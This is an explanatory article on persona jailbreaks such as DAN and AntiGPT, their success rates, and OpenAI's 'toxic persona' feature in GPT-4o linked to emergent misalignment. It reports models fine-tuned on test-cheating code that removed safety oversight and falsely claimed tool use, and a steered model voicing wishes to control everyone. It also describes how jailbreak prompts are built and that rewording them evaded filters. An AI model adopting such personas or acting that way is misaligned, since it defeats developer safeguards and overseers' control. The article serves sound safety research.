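# Persona jailbreaks such as DAN and AntiGPT and the internal features they activate in language models

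## Jailbreaks, personas and how a model's internal state is read

A persona jailbreak is a prompt that tells a chatbot to answer as another character, usually one without the chatbot's rules. Such prompts have circulated since late 2022. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) examined the inner workings of GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. They found one internal feature, out of about 2.1 million, that responds far more strongly to persona jailbreaks than to ordinary prompts. They had set out to study why a model that learns to write unsafe code also starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

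### How a chat model comes to have a character

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large amounts of text, including books, news, code and forum threads. Much of that text consists of people speaking, so predicting it well requires some model of the speaker. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them wants and on what Linda does not know. By the end of pre-training, a model can continue text in the voice of a consultant, a politician or a fictional villain, and none of these voices is its default.

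At this point the model, which researchers call a base model, does little except complete text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model adds George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the second stage, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

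In that second stage, post-training, developers first fine-tune the base model (train it further) on examples of questions with good answers. They then collect human judgements about which of several answers is best, train a separate reward model to imitate those judgements, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many also add a round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. The result is a helpful, honest and harmless default character called the Assistant persona. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines this character from those the model learned in pre-training, though they are unsure how fully this explains the model's behaviour.

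In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) play up to 275 roles and recorded the models' internal state for each. They conclude that post-training steers a model towards the Assistant's region of the space of characters but "only loosely tethers" it there.

### Refusal and jailbreaks

A model post-trained to be harmless answers most requests but refuses those its developers judged dangerous or abusive. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to 13 open-weight chat models, which refused nearly all of them.

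A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give answers that its safety training taught it to refuse. Some jailbreaks leave the model's character alone and disguise the request, for instance as historical research or as material for a novel. A persona jailbreak changes who is supposed to be answering. Two families of these prompts recur in the research:

- DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a family of prompts that ask ChatGPT to play an AI without restrictions. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the GPT-4o work, gives DAN as an example of the prompts on which the feature is most active.
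- AntiGPT prompts ask for a second voice in addition to the model's normal one. The second voice has to give the opposite of the normal answer.

### Activations and directions

Inside the model, text takes the form of lists of numbers. Each token enters as one list and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has two components: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP. Each computes a new list of the same length and adds it to the list already there. With hᵢ for the list belonging to token i, one layer does this:

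h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

next hᵢ = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The value of the residual stream at one layer for one token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) studies two small models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers, and each activation consists of 4,096 numbers.

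An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A direction is a line in that space along which some property, such as refusal or sarcasm, varies. Researchers hypothesize that models represent properties this way. Much of the support comes from experiments in which they push activations along such a line and the model's behaviour changes as expected.

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. Researchers collect a set P of prompts or answers that have the property and a set N that lack it, and subtract one average activation from the other:

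d = (1/|P|) Σ h(p) − (1/|N|) Σ h(n)

where the first sum runs over every p in P and the second over every n in N. For the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The method has an obvious weakness: d picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the harmful instructions also happened to be longer, some of what d measures would be length.

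The projection of a new activation h measures how far it lies along the direction d. It is the dot product h · d̂, where d̂ is d scaled to length one. A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose activations had only two entries, with an average of (5, 2) for P and (1, 2) for N. Then d = (4, 0) and d̂ = (1, 0). A new activation of (3, 7) has a projection of 3, halfway between the projections of the two averages, 5 and 1. Its second entry has no effect because the second entry of d̂ is 0.

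### Sparse autoencoders

Difference in means finds only what a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed at OpenAI, the two steps are:

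z = TopK(E(h − b))

ĥ = Dz + b

The encoder E scores every dictionary entry. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder D holds one direction per entry. It multiplies each remaining score by its direction and adds the results. The term b is a constant offset. Training adjusts E, D and b to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and its score in z is the feature's activity on that token. The SAE that Wang and colleagues trained for GPT-4o has 2.1 million features, with k = 64.

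In a toy version, activations have two numbers, b = 0, k = 1, and there are three features: French text with direction (1, 0), cookery with (0, 1), and villains' speech with (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the encoder projects onto these directions. The activation (3, 4) scores 3 for French, 4 for cookery and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for villains' speech. TopK keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), an exact copy. Villains' speech alone therefore describes an activation that could have been read as a blend of French and cookery. The activation (3, 1) scores 3, 1 and 2.6, so TopK keeps only French, the decoder returns (3, 0), and the squared error is 1.

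Real SAEs also leave sizeable errors. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's pre-training compute. Researchers also have to name the features themselves. They read the passages on which a feature is most active and choose a label such as "villains' speech", but another reader might choose a different one.

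Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on GPT-4o's base model, using pre-training text, and then applied it to the chat version. The SAE behind the GPT-4o result therefore learned its features from general text, without a special collection of jailbreaks. SAEs trained on a base model usually work well on its chat version, which Marks and colleagues count as evidence that post-training reuses concepts from pre-training.

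### Steering

Reading an activation leaves the model as it was. Steering changes the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is a direction, taken from a difference in means or an SAE's decoder, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the property, and a negative α pushes it away. A related operation removes the direction by subtracting the projection: h′ = h − (h · d̂)d̂. When the refusal direction was added to Gemma 7B, a small open-weight model from Google, it refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

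Adding a vector too strongly produces nonsense, so Wang and colleagues capped the strength at the point where 10% of answers became incoherent. OpenAI describes adding a single vector as something of a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning, which can change behaviour more subtly.

### Emergent misalignment

Many of the features in this literature came out of research on fine-tuning. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes without any warning about them. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. This is called emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on insecure code that users had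 requested for teaching, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). One explanation is that insecure code is what a bad character would write, so training on it strengthens the whole character. Wang and colleagues looked for such a character by comparing feature activity before and after fine-tuning, and the feature that responds to persona jailbreaks was among those whose activity had increased.

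The effect is real but less consistent than early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting answers; on 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Size may explain why *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores in all four of the model families it covers, since its two open-weight models also have more than 200 billion parameters. The teaching control is also less convincing than it was, because Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from a GPT-4.1 trained on that dataset when they put cues from the training prompts into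 their questions. Low rates are also hard to interpret. In *Position* (2026), a judge model marked as misaligned 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) given after fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic preferences, about the same rate as insecure code produced on the 48 questions.

### Active, predictive, causal

Researchers make three different claims about a feature and a jailbreak, and the evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another:

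1. **Activity.** The feature is active on the prompt.
2. **Prediction.** The feature's activity predicts whether the answer will be harmful.
3. **Causation.** The feature's activity helps to bring the harmful answer about.

Comparing a feature's activity on jailbreaks and on ordinary prompts is enough to support a claim that it is more active on jailbreaks. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the feature is more active on a random jailbreak than on a random ordinary prompt. Suppose its activity is 9, 7 and 4 on three jailbreaks and 5, 2 and 1 on three ordinary prompts. The jailbreak scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 4 against 5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The GPT-4o feature reaches 0.96 for persona jailbreaks against ordinary instructions. But a feature that only responded to villainous language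 could score just as high, even if the model refused every jailbreak.

Showing that a feature predicts jailbreak success requires a different comparison, between jailbreaks that worked and jailbreaks that failed, using the same statistic or a correlation. Lambert describes a version that uses the projection at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer, to predict how strongly a trait will show. Even if the feature predicts success, the two may share a common cause. For example, a more forceful prompt might increase the feature's activation and separately weaken refusal.

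Showing that an internal direction causes a behavior requires intervening on that direction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which studies how models play economic games, uses projections to measure a trait and steering to test whether the direction controls what the model does. A good test also has a control, because any large enough disturbance can disrupt a model's behavior. Zhong and Li, for example, compare removing a persona direction with removing a random direction at the same layer.

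Even a well-controlled steering experiment may not explain how a jailbreak works. If adding a direction to a model's activations on an ordinary prompt produces harmful answers, the direction can cause such answers, but perhaps only at strengths that no prompt reaches. The most direct way to test whether a given jailbreak works through that direction is to suppress the direction while the model processes the jailbreak prompt and see whether the model refuses again.

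## What DAN and AntiGPT prompts ask for, and how well they work

### The spread of DAN

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. Within weeks, users of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT were sharing prompts that got it to break its own rules. Many of these prompts asked for an "evil" version of the chatbot, but DAN's creator described his as neutral in an interview with Getahun (2023) for *Breaking ChatGPT*. The creator, an electrical engineering student who used the name walkerspider on Reddit, said the prompt only told the model to ignore its preset restrictions and did not ask for bad content. He thought some of those restrictions probably blocked harmless material. He posted the prompt in December after about an hour and a half of testing. A *Washington Post* report in the AI Incident Database quotes his summary of the message to ChatGPT as "Be your real self." Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT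 DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates the first DAN post to 15 December 2022 but credits a different Reddit user, so it is uncertain who wrote the first version.

DAN was intended to be "neutral," but some of its answers were not. The early version claimed it could access human thoughts and blamed the CIA for the Kennedy assassination, which users found funny. It also discussed the "context" of Hitler's atrocities.

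Other users wrote their own numbered versions. David Blunk wrote DAN 3.0. Vice dates DAN 5.0 to 4 February 2023 and both DAN 6.0 and a "Simple DAN" to 7 February. New versions followed OpenAI's fixes. DAN 5.0 added a threat. The character had a stock of tokens, lost some whenever it refused a question, and faced death if it went back to being ChatGPT. Futurism's *DAN vs ChatGPT* quotes a post in which the prompt's creator complained that ChatGPT still sometimes "snaps awake" and refuses to go on as DAN.

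Most of this jailbreaking was a hobby. Fortune (2023) quoted Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society, who saw it as "playful hacker behavior" in a tradition going back to the telephone hackers of the 1950s. Users voted for their favourite prompts on the website Jailbreak Chat. In April 2023 the highest-rated prompt cast ChatGPT as the user's evil confidant, according to *Una recopilación de jailbreaks para ChatGPT con triquiñuelas de todo tipo* (Alvy, 2023). Openly evil characters, which DAN's author had tried to avoid, were therefore at least as popular as DAN.

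### The parts of a persona prompt

DAN prompts and their relatives introduce a named character, usually another AI, and declare that the developer's rules do not bind it. Many ask for two labelled answers to every question, one from ChatGPT and one from the character. For example, Developer Mode, a prompt that appears in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), asks for a standard reply followed by one from a supposed version of ChatGPT that ignores OpenAI's content policy. The prompts usually also pressure the model to stay in role, with devices such as DAN 5.0's tokens or a ban on refusing.

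Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, tested how much some of these parts contribute. They took AIM, the most effective prompt they had collected, in which the model plays an AI without morals, and changed one component at a time. Renaming the AI made little difference. Deleting either the passages about its immorality or the ban on refusing cut the success rate by almost half. They tested only one prompt, and only on requests for misinformation, but the result suggests that the description of the character has an effect beyond that of the order to answer everything.

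### Removing limits and inverting answers

In AntiGPT prompts, the second answer depends on the first. Mindgard's *AntiGPT*, an entry in the security company's catalogue of attacks, describes the second answer as an addendum with the inverse sentiment. Unlike DAN, which has at least a rudimentary personality, AntiGPT has no views of its own because it must reverse whatever ChatGPT would say.

Both prompts aim to make ChatGPT comply with harmful requests that it normally refuses. DAN is a persona with no rule against answering, and AntiGPT is a persona that must do the opposite of what ChatGPT would normally do.

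DAN and AntiGPT prompts differ in how they affect answers to harmless questions. If a user asks whether regular exercise is good for the heart, a model playing DAN has no reason to depart from the ordinary answer, yes, although it might put it more rudely. A model playing AntiGPT has to say no, and it needs some representation of the normal answer in order to reverse it. DAN doesn't require this step, even in versions that also print ChatGPT's answer. An internal feature that represents freedom from rules should therefore respond to both prompts, while one that represents saying the opposite should respond mainly to AntiGPT.

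### Jailbreaks that keep the Assistant

A research or fiction pretext leaves the Assistant persona in place. If the user asks for a scene in which one character explains a crime to another, the Assistant writes the scene, and the criminal is only a character in it. The boundary between fiction and role play is blurred, because the scene becomes role play once the user starts questioning the criminal directly.

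Early classifications defined persona prompts differently. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) sorted 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat and found "pretending" in 97.44% of them. Their category covers research experiments as well as character role play, so the share of true persona prompts must be lower. Yu and colleagues sorted 448 prompts into narrower categories. They counted 218 that ask the model to simulate another AI, which they divided into superior, opposite and alternate models. They also counted 141 that use role play, including imagined scenarios, and only 10 that disguise their intent, for example as research or a joke.

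In Yu and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, prompts that had the model simulate another AI succeeded 27% of the time and role-play prompts 24%, compared with 21% for prompts that disguised the user's intent. This is weak evidence that personas work better, because the 21% figure comes from ten prompts and the researchers counted any answer short of a refusal as a success, even an uninformative one. Pretexts can also be very effective. In 2026, PC Gamer reported on a benchmark in which models were 10 to 20 times more likely to help with a dangerous request when the user hid it in cyberpunk fiction.

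### Prompts found in the wild in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the most extensive early measurements in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts, shared between December 2022 and December 2023, from 14 sources: Reddit forums, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 (9.3%) as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way or posted them in places devoted to jailbreaking. Three people independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

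Amateurs wrote most of these jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared any, 632 did so only once, though 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. The prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt. Most were similar in content to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. This makes them hard to detect by subject matter, and it makes innocent role-play prompts a fair comparison for persona jailbreaks.

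Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording and found 131 groups, 11 of which contained at least nine prompts. The Basic group, which contains the original DAN and its close variants, was the earliest and most widely spread, but it stopped circulating after October 2023, perhaps because OpenAI kept patching ChatGPT against it. Similar wording and similar strategy evidently do not always go together. A group called Opposite follows the AntiGPT design, but the name AntiGPT is a keyword of another group, whose prompts discard the developer's instructions and supply new guidelines.

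The researchers then tested five prompts from each of the 11 large groups on six models. They asked 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's policy restricted, repeating each question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 queries per model. A response counted as a success only if it answered the question, so a general description of a botnet did not count when the question asked how to build one.

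| Model (2023) | No jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The first column is high because the restricted areas included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, on which the models often answered without any jailbreak. Averaging over such questions hides much of what the prompts did. The average jailbreak raised GPT-3.5's rate of answering from 5.3% to 51.7% on illegal activity but lowered it from 96.7% to 89.6% on political lobbying. Some of the characters did not suit the task, and a persona can evidently add grounds for refusal as well as remove them. In one case, the model stayed in role and declined to write campaign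 emails because its character existed to satisfy men's desires.

The groups' answers also differed in tone. An automatic scorer rated more than 13% of the responses to Opposite prompts as toxic, compared with 0.01% for Basic, the DAN group. This fits the distinction between a character without limits and one that has to contradict the normally polite Assistant. It is not a clean test, though, because Shen and colleagues attribute the toxicity to explicit instructions in the prompts, such as to denigrate ChatGPT's original reply.

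Persona prompts written for a specific request could have a larger effect. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023), Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues used such prompts to raise GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.48%.

### Later models

By the end of 2023 the well-known prompts had lost much of their effect on ChatGPT. When Shen and colleagues repeated their test on three versions of GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 68.5% for the March 2023 version, 67.1% for June and 10.3% for November. The rate without a jailbreak stayed at about 41%, so OpenAI had not made the model stricter about the questions themselves. The November version even refused to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of the blocked jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues suspect that an undisclosed safeguard recognised the prompts. Rewording them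 restored much of their effect, and in one test raised the success rate of the most effective prompt from 47.7% to 85.7%. A model that refuses a known DAN prompt may therefore still adopt the same persona when the wording is unfamiliar.

Success rates reported in 2026 differ widely between models. *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere, 2026) lists a 0% success rate for older handcrafted persona prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's open-weight Llama 2, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AIM, the amoral AI persona from 2023, still ranked among the top three of 70 jailbreaks on average across 15 open-weight models. Its average success rate was at least 60%, compared with 44% for the same requests without a jailbreak.

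The 15 models range from Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, to OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025, and a prompt's average across them can differ greatly from its result on a single model. The prompt with the highest average, 73%, reached only 6% on gpt-oss-20b, although other prompts from the same set worked far more often on that model.

It is much less clear how well DAN and AntiGPT work on the leading closed models of 2026. Shukla and colleagues excluded such models from their main comparison because of cost. They tried a selection of jailbreaks on Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and succeeded 21% of the time, though the rate varied considerably with the settings and even the time of day. Closed services also screen what users type before the model sees it, so an outside tester cannot easily tell whether a low success rate comes from the screening, the model's own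 training or both. Research on internal features avoids this problem when it uses open-weight models, which researchers can run without any filter.

### Personas that are not evil

DAN's author wanted a neutral character, and some users found that a kindly one could work too. One jailbreak that Alvy collected in 2023 asks ChatGPT to play the user's sweet-natured late grandmother. Shetty and colleagues provided more systematic evidence by teaching models to write as if they were drunk. *"Drunk" AI is terrible at keeping secrets* (Markovic, September 2026) reported on their work.

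Shetty and colleagues prompted models to answer like a very drunk person texting. They also fine-tuned models on more than 57,000 messages from a Reddit forum about drinking and a website that collects late-night texts, and trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded output resembling drunk writing. Only the prompting is a persona jailbreak in the strict sense, since the other two methods change the model itself.

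On JailbreakBench, GPT-4 complied with 21% of the harmful requests when prompted to act drunk and with 41% after fine-tuning on the drunk messages. Llama 2 complied with 31% when prompted, 51% after fine-tuning and 41% after reinforcement learning. Mistral, a small open-weight model, complied with 90% when prompted. These rates are high for such simple methods, but an automated search for adversarial text reached higher rates on GPT-4 (78%) and Llama 2 (90%).

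The change went beyond harmful requests. In stories where one person confides a secret to another, the original GPT-4 judged it acceptable to pass it on in 6% of cases. This rose to 54% with the drunk prompt and 75% after fine-tuning.

Shetty and colleagues conclude that drunk personas and fine-tuning on drunk messages make models easier to jailbreak through a combination of careless style and lowered inhibition. To test whether the models had simply learned nastiness from the messages, they removed about 11,000 that an automatic classifier rated as toxic and trained again. The resulting model was slightly easier to jailbreak. Bad spelling does not explain the effect either. Prompting models to make typos generally worked less well than the drunk persona, and fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue with added typos fell far short of fine-tuning on drunk messages. A sober but uninhibited persona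 was also generally weaker than the drunk one.

The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, so its success rates are weak evidence about current models. The study is relevant here as evidence about what kinds of persona weaken refusals. A drunk character need not wish anyone harm, but people tend to write drunks as indiscreet and careless about rules, and a model can learn that association from text. The result is consistent with the idea that refusals weaken when the model plays a careless character, malicious or not. It does not show that every change of character has this effect.

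## The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o and its response to persona jailbreaks

Success rates show that persona prompts change a model's answers, but not what changes inside the model. Wang and colleagues found a candidate in GPT-4o, the "toxic persona" feature. OpenAI released their study in June 2025, and they presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. In some experiments, they raised or lowered the feature's activity and measured how the model's behaviour changed. On jailbreak prompts, they only recorded how active the feature was.

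### How the search worked

To create misaligned models to study, the researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. A ninth dataset contained coding tasks with secure and insecure solutions. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the wrong or insecure sets made it misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct sets did not.

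To measure misalignment, the researchers asked each model 44 open-ended questions, most of them harmless. One asks for ten ways to make money quickly, and another asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded each answer from 1 to 5 for evil, and the misalignment score is the percentage of answers that received a 4 or 5. Endorsing crime or wanting to harm people counted as evil, but wishing for more power in reply to a leading question did not. The researchers replaced any answer that was incoherent, off-topic, absurd or a refusal with a new one, so the score does not reflect how often the model refuses.

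They then compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. Their SAE, which they had trained on 136 billion tokens of text, read the residual stream at GPT-4o's middle layer. For each feature i, they averaged the activity zᵢ over all the tokens of the 44 test prompts and took the difference:

Δᵢ = (average zᵢ in the fine-tuned model) − (average zᵢ in the original model)

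The researchers averaged Δᵢ over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and ranked all 2.1 million features by the result. Each feature's number is its rank, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest average increase.

A feature can become more active without affecting what the model does, so the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features in turn, adding the feature's direction to the activation of every token. They began with a strength of 0.4, meaning the added vector was 0.4 times as long as a typical activation at that layer. This is a large change, since a vector of that length turns a typical activation by about 22 degrees if the two are at right angles.

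For the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, the researchers tried 15 strengths between 0.05 and 0.75. They used the highest strength that stayed within their 10% limit on incoherent answers, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect. None of features #1 to #9 made the ten, although their activity had increased more than #10's, so a large change in a feature's activity was evidently a poor guide to its effect.

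Feature #10 had the largest effect, raising GPT-4o's misalignment score from 0% to 57%. The next two features on the list reached 43% and 38%, and the weakest two reached 6%. These differences suggest that the effect depends on the specific feature, since the ten features should have had roughly similar effects if any large disturbance made GPT-4o malicious.

### What steering changes

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on 179 questions covering more kinds of bad behaviour. The table shows the results, in percentages, for the original GPT-4o, the same model steered with feature #10, and two fine-tuned versions.

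| Behaviour | GPT-4o | Steered with #10 | Fine-tuned on obviously wrong health advice | Fine-tuned on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 0 | 57 | 60 | 20 |
| Power-seeking | 0 | 68 | 67 | 33 |
| Recommending illegal acts | 0 | 54 | 96 | 14 |
| Harming vulnerable users | 1 | 34 | 88 | 22 |
| Factual errors | 0 | 0 | 84 | 12 |
| Answering harmful requests instead of refusing | 10 | 11 | 64 | 30 |

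The steered model is about as misaligned overall as the one trained on bad health advice, but the two differ in the other rows. Steering with #10 made GPT-4o recommend crimes without making it wrong about facts, and it answered harmful requests barely more often than before.

The last row is the most relevant to jailbreaks. Artificially activating #10 increased the rate by one percentage point, while activating #31, a sarcasm feature, increased it to 38%. If persona jailbreaks worked simply by activating #10, activating it artificially should have had a similar effect to a jailbreak. The result is evidence against the idea that #10 turns off refusal by itself. It doesn't settle what role #10 plays in jailbreaks, because a persona prompt affects many features at once and #10 might weaken refusal only in combination with others.

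Subtracting feature #10 reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI, this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice, so something besides #10 must sustain the legal model's behaviour. Adding the feature to a normal model had the opposite effect. Together, these results are good evidence that #10 helps to cause malicious answers.

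Wang and colleagues also explain why fine-tuning strengthens this feature. They added #10's direction to the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model predicted the answers in each training set. Its predictions improved on every set of incorrect advice and worsened on almost every set of correct advice. Training rewards better predictions, so a model trained on bad advice can improve its score by making #10 more active, with villainous answers on other subjects as a side effect.

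This explanation does not apply directly to jailbreaks, because a prompt cannot change the model's weights. A persona jailbreak has to activate #10 through the model's input text.

### An early warning at 5% bad data

Because feature #10 became more active in every misaligned model, Wang and colleagues tested whether it could reveal bad training data before the model's behaviour did. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of good and bad answers. Clear misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were bad when the bad answers were subtly wrong health advice, and once 75% were bad when they were insecure code. Feature #10 was already substantially more active at 5%, where the misalignment scores were still about zero.

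The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding solutions that cheat on their tests, for example by altering them. The resulting model scored 0% on the 44 questions, but #10 was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests found misbehavior that the 44 questions had missed. The cheating model removed safety oversight in 45.7% of the scenarios that gave it the chance, compared with 22.9% for the honest one. It also claimed to have used tools it did not have in 17.8% of cases, compared with 6.6%.

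But a model can be misaligned even when #10 is not very active. Wang and colleagues saw this in some models fine-tuned on data written by people, which became slightly incoherent and gave a few misaligned answers. They think a different process caused this. Conversely, when they repaired the insecure-code model with correct health advice, its misalignment fell from 17.7% to 0.5%, but #10 stayed above its original level.

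In the 5% result, the feature's activity showed that the training data contained something that would cause misalignment in larger amounts. It did not predict that the model itself would become malicious, since that model had finished training and did not give malicious answers. The test was a favourable one, because Wang and colleagues had selected #10 using models trained on wrong answers in the same subjects. The cheating experiment is better evidence that the warning extends to new cases.

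### What activates feature #10

Wang and colleagues call #10 the "toxic persona" feature. They base the name on five kinds of evidence.

The researchers first looked at text that people had written for other people. The passages that activated the feature most strongly in the base model were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters. One was a conversation between German airmen of the Second World War who joke about attacks they enjoyed. Others came from a scheming character in fan fiction and a man boasting about a system for seducing women. The feature was often most active on words that are not offensive in themselves, so it appears to depend on who is speaking as well as on vocabulary.

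The researchers then ran the chat version of GPT-4o on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real chatbot conversations. In these conversations, #10 was most active on jailbreak prompts and the responses to them, and on passages that users themselves had described as offensive. In one example, the user asks the chatbot to play a career counsellor who ignores ethics and the law. This pattern led to the test on jailbreak prompts, the third kind of evidence.

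For the fourth, they read what GPT-4o wrote when they steered it with #10. Its answers resembled those of a comic-book villain. When offered a single wish, it wrote that it wanted unlimited control over everyone's lives.

The last piece of evidence comes from a method called the logit lens. A language model holds an output vector u for every token in its vocabulary, and it chooses the next token by comparing these vectors with its final activation. The logit lens skips the remaining layers and compares them directly with a feature's direction:

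score(token) = u · d

The tokens closest to feature #10 include "killing", "attackers" and "executions", but also "allot" and "/car", which have no obvious connection with villainy. The list is therefore supporting evidence at best.

The first two kinds of evidence are limited because both rely on the passages where #10 is most active, a tiny fraction of the text that activates it. At lower levels, the feature might respond to something broader, such as conflict or crude language. All five kinds of evidence suggest that #10 is related to malicious speech, but they don't settle whether it represents a character or only a way of talking.

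### The test on jailbreak prompts

Many jailbreaks do not involve a persona, so Wang and colleagues wanted to know which kind #10 responds to. They took 15,000 prompts from Shen and colleagues' dataset and, for comparison, 15,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset for training assistants.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini labelled each prompt yes or no, based on whether the prompt told a model to adopt an "atypical and transgressive" persona and described that persona in detail. The researchers then scored each prompt by the highest activity of feature #10 on any of its tokens.

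This peak separated persona jailbreaks from the harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from prompts in the jailbreak dataset that o3-mini had not labelled as persona jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The feature was only slightly active on the harmless instructions and had intermediate activity on the other jailbreaks.

This is the main quantitative evidence that #10 responds to persona jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues report on these jailbreaks as a class, without separate figures for DAN and AntiGPT, so their test cannot show whether #10 responds differently to a character without limits than to one that reverses ChatGPT's answers.

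### Were all 15,000 prompts jailbreaks?

Wang and colleagues describe the 15,000 prompts as jailbreaks, but only 1,405 of the 15,140 prompts that Shen and colleagues collected were jailbreaks. Any 15,000 different prompts from the collection must include at least 13,595 ordinary ones, such as requests to act as a translator or a storyteller.

Another possible source is the set of 107,250 queries that Shen and colleagues used in their tests. A sample of 15,000 from this set would consist entirely of jailbreaks, but many would be near-copies because all the queries use the same 55 jailbreak prompts. A result based on 55 prompts is much less certain than one based on 15,000, because a few popular wordings could determine it.

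Wang and colleagues do not explain how they drew their sample. It probably came from the full collection, since 15,000 is close to 15,140. If so, the figure of 0.93 needs a different interpretation, because the comparison group, supposedly other jailbreaks, would consist mostly of prompts that are not jailbreaks.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose o3-mini labelled 1,000 of the 15,000 prompts as persona jailbreaks, and the remaining 14,000 consisted of 400 other jailbreaks and 13,600 ordinary prompts. The AUROC against the whole comparison group is the average of the AUROCs against its two parts, weighted by their size. Now suppose #10 could not distinguish persona jailbreaks from other jailbreaks at all, which gives 0.5 for that part, but scored 0.943 against ordinary prompts:

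(400/14,000) × 0.5 + (13,600/14,000) × 0.943 ≈ 0.93

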